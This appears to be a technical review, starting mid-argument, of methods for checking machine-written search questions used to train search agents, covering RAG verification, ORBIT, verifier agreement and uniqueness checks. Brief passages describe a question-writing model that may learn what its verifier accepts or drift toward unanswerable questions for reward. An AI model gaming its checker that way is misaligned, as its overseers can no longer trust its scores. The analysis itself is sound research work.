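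However, the question is easier than intended. The writer was supposed to make it require three searches, but the solver needed only two, because the garden leads to everything the orangery does. One search might have been enough, since Castle Drogo was the last castle built in England and "20th-century castle in Devon" may identify it without Lutyens or the garden. RAG verification can't detect that the question is too easy, because a verifier passes it whether the verifier uses one document or all of them.

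Questions of this kind are common. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call them "pseudo multi-hop" in *SearchMaster*. They had a separate model, GLM-5, label 10,000 questions that a 9-billion-parameter model wrote from a simple prompt. Only 24% needed several documents. Another 47% could be solved with a single lookup, and the remaining 29% revealed the answer or lacked support in the retrieved evidence. When the question-writing model had to lay out a chain of linked facts before writing each question, the share that needed several documents rose to 46%, and after training it reached 79%.

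### What the test adds to training

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without RAG verification. The scores below are average percentages on three sets of general questions and four sets of multi-hop questions, which require facts from several documents. The first row comes from the results they report for the untrained model.

| Training | General | Multi-hop |
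|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Without verification | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With verification, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With verification, one unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| With verification, four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With verification, seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Training without verification brought almost no improvement. Adding verification raised the general score by 9 points, far more than chance is likely to explain. The multi-hop results are less certain because most of the test sets are samples of 500 questions and one has only 125, so a multi-hop average can shift by nearly three points depending on which questions happen to be chosen. Only the run with four unrelated documents scored clearly above the untrained model. The scores also rise and fall as the number of documents grows, and each setting has only one result, so four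 may not be the best number in general.

Verification could help in two ways. It removes bad questions from the solver's training, which is the explanation Lu and colleagues give. It also keeps the question writer from being rewarded when the solver fails on a question with no findable answer. Without verification, the writer may drift towards such questions, and the solver then learns little because every attempt fails. The ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system) does not separate these effects or measure how many of the accepted keys are right.

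Results from a system without RAG verification suggest that the second effect may be large. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) instructs the question writer to base each step on retrieved passages and gives it no credit for difficulty when every attempt by the solver fails. Its 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.6% on seven sets of questions, against 32.7% for an agent trained on human-written questions. A self-play system can therefore train a useful search agent without this test if the question writer has no reason to produce impossible questions. However, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their measures "reduce, but do not eliminate" incorrect and ambiguous answers in the keys.

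Sound questions must also stay hard enough for the solver to learn from. When Lu and colleagues kept the question writer fixed and trained only the solver, the average score across all seven test sets rose from 41.5% to 44.2%, compared with 49.5% when they trained both. The solver soon answered about 90% of the fixed writer's questions correctly and had little left to learn from them.

During training, the share of the writer's questions that passed the checks rose from near 0% to about 50%. A separate model gave the questions higher difficulty ratings as training went on, so they didn't pass more often by becoming easier. Lu and colleagues interpret the rise as an improvement in quality, which is probably part of the explanation, though some of the rise may come from the writer learning the required format. But the pass rate would rise in the same way if the writer had learned what the verifier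 tends to accept, so someone has to check a sample of accepted questions by other means to tell the difference.

A fall in the acceptance rate is easier to interpret. In one run, Lu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the question writer's reward for each question that failed, and the acceptance rate collapsed towards zero. The solver's rewards rose at the same time, which could be mistaken for progress, but they rose because the solver was training repeatedly on a small stock of old questions.

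### When the collected documents are too narrow

The verifier receives only the documents the question writer found, so it can't tell when a question with one answer in those documents has many more outside them. Lu and colleagues give the example of a writer that reads five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The verifier compares the five birth dates and picks the right person, but a solver with access to all of Wikipedia can't know which five people the question refers to.

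The unrelated documents are meant to prevent this. If one of them is about somebody born earlier, the verifier's answer changes and the question fails. The writer can't predict which documents the program will add, so its questions are more likely to pass if they stand on their own.

We can estimate how often the trick would still work. Suppose all four added documents are biographies and their subjects' birth dates follow the same pattern as those of the original five. Each of the nine people is then equally likely to have been born first. The key stays the same if the earliest-born is one of the original five, which has a 5/9 chance, or 56%. With seven added biographies, the chance is 5/12, or 42%. The real chance of passing is higher because many of the added documents won't be about people. Adding more documents also makes the verifier's task harder, and Lu and colleagues attribute the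 lower scores with seven added documents to confusion during verification.

Unrelated documents help even less with a second kind of question. Given the answer "Otis Williams", the writer ran one search on the name. It returned passages about Williams, who co-founded the Motown group the Temptations, an actor who once played him, and the musician Johnny Otis. The writer then wrote the question "Temptations singer". Williams is the only member of the group with his own passage in those results, so a verifier has little reason to name anyone else. An unrelated document would expose the ambiguity only if it mentioned another of the group's singers, and documents from searches on random topics almost never do.

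One of the solver's attempts at this question answered "David Ruffin", who was a lead singer of the Temptations, and was marked wrong. Another ran four searches, found several singers and settled on "Otis Williams". If one attempt in five names Williams, it gets an advantage of +0.8 and the others get −0.2 each, although all five may have named a member of the group. The solver is therefore learning to guess which singer the question writer had in mind. The second Alderby library would cause the same problem, since a verifier that has only the pages about the first one will answer 1931.

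Documents that resemble the question are a better challenge than random ones. When the solver searched for "Temptations singer", the first result was a passage on Terry Weeks, another of the group's lead singers. In *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answers each generated question twice, once from its source documents and once from the top 40 results of a keyword search. The system keeps the question if the two answers are similar enough. The search results are likely to include passages about rival answers, like the one on Weeks, and some of these will change the second answer.

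Goel and colleagues designed this step mainly to confirm that a weak search engine can find the evidence. A thorough check for rival answers needs separate searches. The step also compares the two answers loosely, using a token-level F1 score that measures how many words they share. "12 May 1931" and "12 May 1913" share two words out of three and score 0.67, so they would count as the same date under a lenient threshold.

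### Clues that the evidence does not support

A verifier can reach the key even when part of the question is false. The question writer searched for the answer "George Smith" and first found a politician, a historian and an artist of that name. The writer chose the politician, George P. Smith of Alberta, who had run a trading store in the settlement of Duhamel. The finished question asks for the politician who "established a crucial trading store" that turned a small community into an important hub for the fur trade, and who developed strong relationships with indigenous peoples.

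Smith did have a profitable fur business and good relations with the Métis and Saulteaux peoples. But he bought the store in 1902 rather than establishing it. There is also no support for the claim that the store transformed the community. One retrieved passage describes Duhamel as a hamlet, and Smith is known for building up a different town, Camrose, where he opened another store. The claim first appears in the writer's notes, in a summary of the search results, as a statement that Smith developed the store into a trading hub. The writer then presented the transformation as a fact in the question.

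The notes contain a second invented claim. After a search returned passages on the history of Alberta and on two trading companies, the writer noted that a town "like Red Deer could have been" a trading centre. A few lines later, it listed this role as a "key fact". The claim stayed out of the question only because the writer happened not to use it.

The solver still found Smith, on its third search. It correctly summarized the passage as describing a man who bought a store, but then added "leading to the establishment of a trading hub", which came from the question rather than the passage. A verifier can easily make the same mistake, because it is looking for the best match among a few documents, and a politician with a fur-trading store in Alberta is a close match even if two details are wrong.

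The first two searches also returned Cornelius Hiebert, another Alberta politician, who helped set up a general store in a new village. A more careful solver that took "established" literally might choose Hiebert and lose the reward. The key is also ambiguous, because "George Smith" could mean more than one person, and a judging model could accept the historian as correct.

RAG verification gives one verdict on the whole question, so it can't locate a false clue. Tan and colleagues have their verifier judge directly whether the question is valid, whether the search record supports the answer and whether the chain of facts is logically sound. This prompts the verifier to consider the links between the facts, but it still gives a single overall judgment. The verifier is also a frozen copy of the model that writes the questions.

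### How much supervision remains

Lu and colleagues say the gains from Search Self-play come "without any supervision". The system needs no human-written question-answer pairs and no demonstrations of how to search, but it does depend on outside help in two other places.

In the formal objective, the solver itself checks the questions, but in the experiments the default verifier is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whatever the size of the model in training. A 7-billion-parameter solver therefore trains on questions checked by a model more than four times its size. A stronger verifier is not essential, because the method also improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself, from 55.1% to 58.5%, with a verifier no stronger than the model in training. That gain was smaller than the 8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the larger model started from a higher score.

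The answers also help. All 50,000 come from existing training sets, including those of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two collections of questions with human-checked answers. Lu and colleagues discard the original questions, but the answers still reflect human work, because somebody chose each one as a short, definite reply to a sensible question. Natural Questions and HotpotQA also supply two of the seven test sets, so the solver practises on the kinds of answer it will meet in the test. A developer applying the method to maintenance manuals, for example, would first have to find a suitable list of answers.

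Yue and colleagues make a similar criticism and let their question writer choose its own answers. This method doesn't need a list of answers, but it no longer guarantees that every key is a real name or date.

### Reaching the key from insufficient evidence

A verifier may also match the key when the documents don't contain enough to work it out. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how often this happens. It defines the context (the documents a model receives with a question) as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. The definition does not mention the key, so the documents can be sufficient for an answer that is false or that differs from the key.

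Two of their examples show how strict the definition is. A document saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. A document saying that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

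Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions and their documents by hand and tested several automatic raters on them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its instructions, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. A program that only checked whether the correct answer appeared in the documents agreed 81% of the time. When that program found the answer, the documents were insufficient in 13% of cases, so finding the key in the documents is only weak evidence that they support it.

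They then used the rater to sort the questions in three existing datasets and had several models answer them. With insufficient documents, the leading models of 2024 gave the correct answer 35–62% of the time. Joren and colleagues believe that most of these answers came from memory, but they found other causes. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a good chance of guessing which of two bands has more members. It may also fill in a missing link from general knowledge, or happen to choose the intended reading of an ambiguous question. The rater also misjudged some cases. Correct answers from insufficient documents remained common even after the researchers removed every question that the model could answer without documents.

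The same thing can happen in RAG verification. If the Alderby evidence is missing the page that names Ruth Hale as the designer, a verifier given only one library and one year will probably answer 1931 anyway, and the question will pass. If the remaining page misprints the year as 1913 and the key is 1931, the test should reject the question, but a verifier that has memorized the true year may answer 1931 anyway and pass it.

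The more questions the writer produces without sufficient evidence, the more of them will pass the test. Suppose a verifier reaches the key for 85% of questions with sufficient evidence and 45% of the rest, which is within the range that Joren and colleagues found. If a fifth of the candidates lack sufficient evidence, so will about 12% of the accepted questions. If half of the candidates lack it, about 35% of the accepted questions will too. A larger verifier reads more accurately but can also answer more questions from memory, so replacing a small model with a large one can make this error more common. A closed-book test, in which a model tries the question with no documents, removes some of the questions that a verifier could answer from memory, but not those where the documents supply part of the answer and memory or guesswork supplies the rest.

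RAG verification and a sufficiency rating can therefore be more informative together than either is alone. The sufficiency rater receives the question and the evidence but not the key.

| Is the evidence sufficient? | Does the verifier reach the key? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The evidence leads to the key |
| Yes | No | The key conflicts with the evidence, or the verifier failed to combine the facts |
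| No | Yes | The verifier guessed, remembered the answer or assumed a missing link |
| No | No | The evidence is incomplete, or the question is too vague |

RAG verification alone would accept the questions in the third row. Those in the second row deserve a closer look before anyone discards them. In some similar cases, Joren and colleagues found that the dataset's answer contradicted its source. In others, the model had the right information but combined it incorrectly. The key needs correcting if it contradicts the source, but the question may be good if the model made the error.

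The rater works from the same documents as the verifier, so it can also miss valid answers that those documents leave out. If the only evidence is a passage about Otis Williams, "Temptations singer" has a plausible answer, and a rater applying the definition would call the evidence sufficient.

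## Checking each claim in the question with separate verifiers

A model can reach the right answer without confirming everything the question states. *ORBIT* (Thakur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints a search agent's attempt to identify a 1957 collection of nature essays. The question mentions a chapter in which a boy finds a sunfish in a city creek, and an author who later became president of the American Institute of Human Paleontology. The agent's searches for the sunfish returned almanac pages for 1957 and a forum about Sunfish sailing boats. A search for the presidency happened to turn up Loren Eiseley's *The Immense Journey*, and another search confirmed the year. None of the printed results mentions the sunfish chapter, and the agent noted that it could not confirm the presidency, but it called the match "conclusive" and gave the right answer.

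A solver can reasonably stop before checking every clue, but a verifier that does the same can miss a false one, as RAG verification sometimes does. Checking claim by claim means finding a supporting passage for each claim in the question.

### From a question to a list of claims

A claim is a statement that can be true or false by itself. The question about Ruth Hale's library in Alderby contains four claims once the key is filled in.

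| Claim | Where the support has to come from |
|---|---|
| Ruth Hale designed the Marsh Street Library | A sentence on the first page |
| The Marsh Street Library is in Alderby | A sentence on the first page |
| Both pages describe the same building | Matching details on the two pages |
| The Marsh Street Library opened in 1931 | A sentence on the second page |

Each claim names its subject in full, so a verifier can judge it without the rest of the question. The verifier receives one claim with its cited passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. A failed claim shows whether to repair the answer key or the question's wording. For example, the key needs attention if the second page gives 1913, while the wording needs attention if the first page describes Hale as the builder.

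Some claims are easy to leave off the list because they aren't stated in the question. One is that the two pages describe the same building. Another is the opening year, which is the answer to be found.

Checking more claims also creates more chances to reject a good question. If a verifier confirms 95% of true claims and its errors are independent, a good question with five claims passes only 77% of the time.

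### How ORBIT checks its questions

Thakur and colleagues wanted to build a large set of difficult search questions without paying for model or search services. They started with Wikipedia page titles from 15 subject areas. They then used DeepSeek-V3.1's free chat website, with web search turned on, to write a question and a short answer for each title. This took two to three months and produced 44,100 pairs.

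The same model then received each question and answer again, with instructions to search the web, list the criteria the answer had to meet, and cite a page for each. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, read the result and removed pairs whose answers were wrong or met only some of the criteria. Questions in the finished dataset average 4.4 verification statements each.

For the next check, a program downloaded the cited pages. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered the question from these pages and then compared its answer with the key. If the two didn't match, gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from OpenAI, tried the same task. Thakur and colleagues list the key among the inputs for this step, but the prompt they print for answering the question doesn't include it. A model that could see the key could repeat it instead of answering from the pages.

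| Stage | Pairs remaining | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers generated | 44,100 | – |
| Self-verification with a citation for each criterion | 27,100 | 61.5% |
| Check by two other models against the downloaded pages | 19,790 | 73% |

The second check is a form of RAG verification and passes a pair if either model reaches the answer in the key. Neither model checks the individual claims, so only the model that wrote the question checks its clues one by one. That model also selects the criteria to list and the pages the other models will read.

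One ORBIT question asks for the exact running time of a 2017 animated film set inside a smartphone's messaging app, and the key is 86 minutes. The question also describes the film's director, main character, voice cast and studio. The published summary of supporting facts marks five clues as confirmed, which together identify *The Emoji Movie*, but no line confirms the running time. The key may well be right, but requiring a separate line for the answer would have shown that the summary doesn't support it.

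A ticked line can also contain evidence that doesn't match its clue. A sports question describes an Olympic champion who had set a world record in a different event "earlier that same year". The key is the men's 1500 metres at the 1980 Games, which Sebastian Coe won, but the summary cites his 800 metres record from July 1979. The clue happens to be true, because Coe also broke the 1,000 metres record in Oslo in July 1980. In a geography question, UNESCO makes an announcement in a city that "shares its name with a famous aviation pioneer". The ticked line gives Paris because the aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont lived there, which doesn't support the clue. A solver that took the wording literally would look for a different city.

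These summaries are for readers, and the model's own records may contain more. The errors are still easy to spot because each clue has its own line of evidence.

### Good questions among the rejects

Thakur and colleagues also examined 400 to 500 rejected pairs by hand, with help from GPT-5.2 and its search tool, and restored 210 of them, or between 42% and 53%. The last automatic check had rejected 7,310 pairs. If the same share of those were sound, the check discarded roughly 3,100 to 3,800 good questions.

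This estimate is uncertain because Thakur and colleagues don't describe the pairs they examined as a random sample. If they chose pairs that looked promising, the share of good questions among all the rejects is lower. They may also have stopped when they had enough pairs, since the 210 bring the total to exactly 20,000, although their table of statistics counts 20,147. Because they relied on another language model, some of the restored pairs may also be flawed.

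Based on this result, the filter probably rejects more than a handful of good questions, but the result doesn't show how many bad ones it accepts. Estimating that number would require a similar review of a random sample of the 19,790 pairs that passed.

Losing a good question is usually less harmful than keeping a wrong key, because the system can write another question. But the losses may not be random, since a good question is more likely to fail if its pages don't download properly or its reasoning is too hard for the verifiers. Strict filtering can therefore leave a dataset with too many easy questions from sources that download reliably.

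### Results of training on ORBIT

To test the dataset, Thakur and colleagues used GRPO to train three search agents from the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. All three trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Two also trained on synthetic questions, which made up a third of their mix. The scores below are percentages of exact matches. The first column averages scores on seven sets of questions about Wikipedia, and FRAMES is a harder set of multi-hop questions.

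| Agent | Synthetic questions | Average of seven sets | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-4B | None | 40.1 | 14.7 |
| InfoSeeker-4B | InfoSeek, an earlier dataset | 44.8 | 18.5 |
| ORBIT-4B | ORBIT | 49.1 | 24.2 |

ORBIT-4B did best on all seven sets. It also did best with an older copy of Wikipedia and a different retrieval model, though its average lead over InfoSeeker-4B narrowed from 4.3 to 3.6 points.

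ORBIT is evidently useful for training, but these results don't show how much its checks contributed. Measuring that would require training another agent on the unfiltered pairs. When Thakur and colleagues raised ORBIT's share of the training mix from a third to four-sevenths, the average over all eight sets fell from 46.0% to 43.3%. They conclude that small agents also need easier questions. Wrong keys in ORBIT could also explain the drop, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

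### Requiring verifiers to agree

ORBIT's last check accepts a question if one of two models gives the same answer as the key. Other systems require every verifier to agree, which excludes more wrong keys but also discards more good questions.

*SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) generates questions from a network of scientific papers linked by citations. For each question, a program randomly draws four verifiers from a pool of twenty models. Each verifier runs its own searches and judges whether the key is correct and whether it is the only answer. The question is kept only if all four judge that both are true. Because the draw is random, the dataset benefits from many models even though each question needs only four.

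*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) filters Chinese medical questions through two rounds of agreement checks. In the first, one model answers the question several times, and every answer must match the key. This removes questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. In the second, several different models answer the question, and all their answers must match the key. This can catch a mistake that the first model makes every time.

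Lin and colleagues also recheck questions that failed because a search service broke down or a program couldn't read the output. A similar step might have saved some of ORBIT's good questions. But it should cover only technical failures, because every extra attempt could let a wrong key through. A verifier that wrongly accepts 20% of bad keys in one attempt would accept 36% in two independent attempts if one acceptance were enough.

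Suppose each of four verifiers accepts 20% of bad keys and 90% of good ones. If their errors are independent, all four accept a bad key with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. They all accept a good key with probability 0.9⁴, so they keep only 66% of the good questions. If the verifiers always make the same errors, using all four gives the same result as using one, which accepts 20% of the bad keys and 90% of the good ones.

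Losing good questions matters less when there are many candidates. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested this trade-off with a model that checks its own solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems. Each solution goes through three kinds of check, with up to five verdicts for each, and must pass every time. In mathematics, the strictest setting worked best when the model produced eight candidate solutions per problem, raising scores on two competitions by 10.0 and 6.7 points. With fewer candidates, strict checking could leave too few solutions to train on. In coding, training on unfiltered solutions lowered the model's scores. These experiments tested solutions rather than answer keys, but a system that can easily write more questions can similarly discard many of them and still have enough.

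### How often verifiers make the same mistake

Adding verifiers helps more when their errors are more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this independence on a task close to claim checking. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their decisions on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people.

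The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

Because their errors were correlated, nine models gave only 2.18 effective votes. The same correlation would leave four verifiers with about 1.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent.

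Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs that people disagree about, so some of the models' errors are defensible readings. Verifiers may do better on names and dates. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about claim checking, because the models made the same mistakes when given the text.

The middle column of the next table applies Kohli's correlation of 0.391 to the four verifiers in the worked example. The calculation assumes that some questions are more misleading than others, so each verifier's chance of error varies between questions by enough to produce that correlation.

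| Four verifiers who must all agree | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.391 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad keys accepted | 0.16% | About 5% | 20% |
| Good keys kept | 66% | About 78% | 90% |
| Bad keys among accepted questions, if 30% of candidates have one | 0.1% | About 2.6% | 8.7% |

Under these assumptions, four verifiers are still much better than one, but they accept about thirty times as many bad keys as they would if their errors were independent.

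Models also share errors when they answer from memory. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

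SciLENS's pool contains six models from Anthropic and fourteen from OpenAI, so the chance that all four verifiers for a question come from OpenAI is about 21%. Adding models from other companies should help, but perhaps not by much. After accounting for differences in accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Stronger verifiers may therefore make fewer mistakes, but other strong verifiers are less likely to catch the ones that remain.

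The problem may be worse in specialist subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often overruled it. The paper concludes that better individual models or outside evidence would improve reliability, but consensus would not. Similarly, when a panel accepts a factual claim but its members are likely to share a blind spot, *JuryProbe* (2026) sends the claim to be checked against evidence.

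### Models that check their own work

Shared errors should be most common when a model checks its own work, as in ORBIT's claim-by-claim stage. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often answers accepted by a verifier were correct than unchecked answers. Verification helped least when models checked their own answers and most when the verifier came from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or from their own family. Verification helped most in mathematics and logic, so it may help less with factual questions.

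A model may accept its own wrong answer because it is repeating its original mistake rather than favouring itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for wrong answers from a similarly capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

Studies that try to isolate self-preference disagree on whether it persists when authorship is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when it didn't know who had written it. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task designed to separate self-preference from writing style and quality, and found that self-preference disappeared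 when authorship was hidden. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had made it.

Hiding who wrote a question is therefore a sensible precaution that takes almost no effort, but it can't correct a false belief that the writer and verifier share. A verifier from another model family is better for that, although Kohli's results suggest that it will still share some of the writer's errors.

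### Deriving the answer again through tools

Another way to reduce shared errors is to have the verifier reach the answer by a different method. *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 200 financial questions that require one to six linked steps. One step might be to find which liquor company had the highest revenue in the third quarter of 2024, and the next to find a fact about that company.

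The verifier for each step receives only the question. It works out which companies, dates and measures to look up, retrieves the figures from a financial database and checks whether they agree with the proposed answer. A model that names the most famous liquor brand from memory passes only if the figures happen to agree. If the wording doesn't specify what to look up, the system treats the question as ambiguous and writes a new one.

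Only steps that pass can become part of a longer question. The combined question then goes through two more checks for errors introduced by joining the steps. The first tests whether the question is clear and keeps the intermediate answers hidden, and the second tests whether the answer follows from the evidence.

Five models then use the database to answer the finished question. The question passes if at least three agree, and human experts settle the remaining cases. If errors are independent and occur at the rates in the worked example, a three-out-of-five rule would keep 99% of good keys but accept 5.8% of bad ones. This rule loses far fewer good questions than requiring four verifiers to agree, but it accepts many more bad ones.

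All five models use the same database that supplied the original answer, so a wrong figure in that database could pass every automatic check. To guard against this, 16 financial experts used public search engines to look up all 572 intermediate and final answers. In a separate double-blind review of 30% of the questions at each difficulty level, 95% passed.

Few developers could pay people to check a training set of 20,000 questions this thoroughly, and many subjects have no suitable database. A cheaper option is to have each verifier run its own searches, as in SciLENS, instead of giving every verifier the pages that the question writer chose. One bad page is then less likely to mislead every verifier, unless the other pages they find have copied it.

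## Checking that no other answer fits

Separate searches can confirm every claim in a question and still miss a second answer. *LoHoSearch* (2026), which presents difficult search questions based on Wikipedia, uses a search agent to confirm that the key satisfies every condition in the question. Otis Williams would pass that test for "Temptations singer", but so would the group's other singers, so a check for uniqueness also has to search for other answers that fit.

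Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BMGQ*, state the condition formally. A question *Q* imposes a set of constraints, C(*Q*), on a collection of entities *V*, such as people, companies or buildings. The entities that satisfy all the constraints form the set

A = {*v* ∈ *V* : *v* ⊨ C(*Q*)}

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The key is unique if A has exactly one member, or |A| = 1.

The condition rules out only other answers that are in the collection. In BMGQ, *V* contains the entities in an evidence graph, which a program builds by following links outwards from the answer's web page. The program favours variety, so when the answer is Japan Airlines, the graph includes several cities, a televised song contest and an actor whose portrait appeared on one of the airline's planes. But the entities most likely to fit the same question are other airlines, and the condition doesn't cover any that are missing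 from the graph, so a question can have one answer in *V* and several on the web.

### How obfuscation lets in other answers

Obfuscation, also called fuzzing, replaces the names and dates in a question with vaguer descriptions so that a solver has much less to search for. For example, Qiu and colleagues suggest replacing "Japan Airlines", which a solver can type straight into a search engine, with "a major East Asian carrier". But the new description also fits Korean Air and Cathay Pacific.

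*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of when this does harm. The question asks for a film's release year, and the key is 2012, for *The Dark Knight Rises*. The first two rows below follow that example, and the third adds an invented step.

| Stage | Actors in the film | Films that fit | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine | *The Dark Knight Rises* | 2012 |
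| Roles | The actors who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job* | *The Dark Knight Rises* | 2012 |
| One role made vaguer | The same Churchill and Croker actors, and another British actor | *Batman Begins*, *The Dark Knight*, *The Dark Knight Rises* | 2005, 2008, 2012 |

In the second row, the solver has to identify three actors before it can look for the film. The question is harder but no less precise, because each role belongs to one person. The third row changes only Hardy's description. The key still satisfies every clue, but now so do two earlier films, in which Christian Bale is the other British actor.

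Small changes of wording can have the same effect. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) gives examples of several kinds of obfuscation. "Founded in 1949" becomes "founded in the late 1940s", which covers four or five years, so it fits perhaps four or five times as many organizations. "Won the Nobel Prize twice" becomes "won the Nobel Prize more than once", which also fits the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has won three times.

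Lin and colleagues vary the method by type of entity, replacing people with their occupations or relationships, numbers with ranges, and medical terms with symptoms, which several diseases may share. After each round of rewriting, the model goes through a checklist that includes whether the question still has a single answer. This check takes little work, but it can catch only the alternative answers that the model generates when reviewing its own rewrite.

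### How many clues are enough

Adding clues can restore the precision that obfuscation removes. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers, and each clue fits 5% of them independently of the others. After *k* clues, the average number of wrong answers that fit every clue is about 10,000 × 0.05ᵏ. If *r* is that average, the chance that no wrong answer fits is about e⁻ʳ. The table also shows the results if obfuscation makes each clue fit 10% of the possible answers instead.

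| Clues | Average rivals, 5% clues | Chance of a unique key | Average rivals, 10% clues | Chance of a unique key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | Almost none | 100 | Almost none |
| 3 | 1.25 | 29% | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 94% | 1 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.1 | 90% |

If each clue fits 5% of the candidates, a question with three clues probably has a rival answer, and adding a fourth clue makes a rival unlikely. But if all four clues are twice as vague, so that each fits 10% of the candidates, there are 2⁴, or 16, times as many rivals, and most of the questions have more than one answer.

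These figures assume the clues are independent, which clues about one person or building rarely are. Suppose the answer is an architect, and the clues are the region where she worked, the architecture school she attended, a professional society she joined, and the fact that she designed a library in the 1930s. Each clue fits 5% of the 10,000 candidates, so if they were independent, we would expect 0.06 rivals to remain. But 60% of the 500 architects who worked in the region went to the same school, and 80% of those joined the society, which leaves 240 candidates after three clues. If the library clue still fits 5% of them, 12 remain, about 190 times the estimate that assumed independence.

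The film question has the same weakness. Few films feature any given pair of actors, but Oldman and Caine appear together in three because both had recurring roles in one series.

Human-written questions can have this problem too. While grading answers to BrowseComp, a human-written set of hard search questions, Chen and colleagues found one that asks for an actor and whose answer key is Rishi Kapoor. According to the clues, the actor was born in the 1950s to a father who was born in the 1920s and married in the 1940s. The actor married between 1975 and 1985, had two children as of 2023, and went to a school founded in the 1940s. The dates narrow the search less than they seem to because they mostly follow from one another. A man born in the 1920s is quite likely to marry in the 1940s and have a son in the 1950s. Matthew Modine also fits every clue. He attended the Stella Adler Studio of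 Acting, which opened in 1949 and counts as "a school". Asking for a secondary school might have excluded him.

Qiu and colleagues also report, from an internal review, that many BrowseComp questions seem to have several plausible answers, though they don't say how many.

### Sending an attacker to look for rivals

Counting clues is unreliable, so some systems search directly for other answers that fit the clues. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts from an answer and adds clues until a search finds no other answer that fits.

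1. A program picks an answer from a knowledge graph. The answer must have enough documents about it and a moderate number of links to other entities.
2. A language model reads the documents and lists the answer's attributes under five headings: places, times, numbers, categories and relations to other entities.
3. The system works backwards from the answer through the graph, and a model selects four to eight intermediate entities for the chain of reasoning.
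4. A model in the role of generator writes two or three obfuscated clues from the list of attributes.
5. An attacker searches for entities other than the answer that satisfy all the current clues.
6. If the attacker finds one, an analyser adds at least one clue to tell the answer apart from its rivals, and the attacker tries again. The loop ends when the attacker finds nothing and there are enough clues. It runs for at most ten rounds.
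7. A model turns the clues into a question, and further checks obscure names that would give the answer away. The system also discards questions that leading models can answer without searching.

For the Alderby question, the attacker might find Ruth Hale's other library, which opened in 1938. The analyser could then add that the building stands beside a canal, if that is true only of the Marsh Street library. In the next round, the attacker would have to find another Alderby library by Hale beside a canal.

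### What a failed search shows

Zhu and colleagues argue that the loop converges because each round adds a clue that removes some of the rivals. They conclude that the final clues give "high-confidence answer uniqueness". The first part of the argument is sound. An extra clue can't readmit an entity that an earlier clue excluded, so the set of rivals can only shrink. But the loop stops when the attacker fails to find a rival, even if some remain.

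Suppose the attacker has a 60% chance of finding any given rival. If there are ten rivals, it will miss all of them only about once in 10,000 searches, but if there is only one, it will miss it 40% of the time. The loop is therefore good at shortening a long list of rivals but much worse at finding the last one, which is also likely to be the most obscure.

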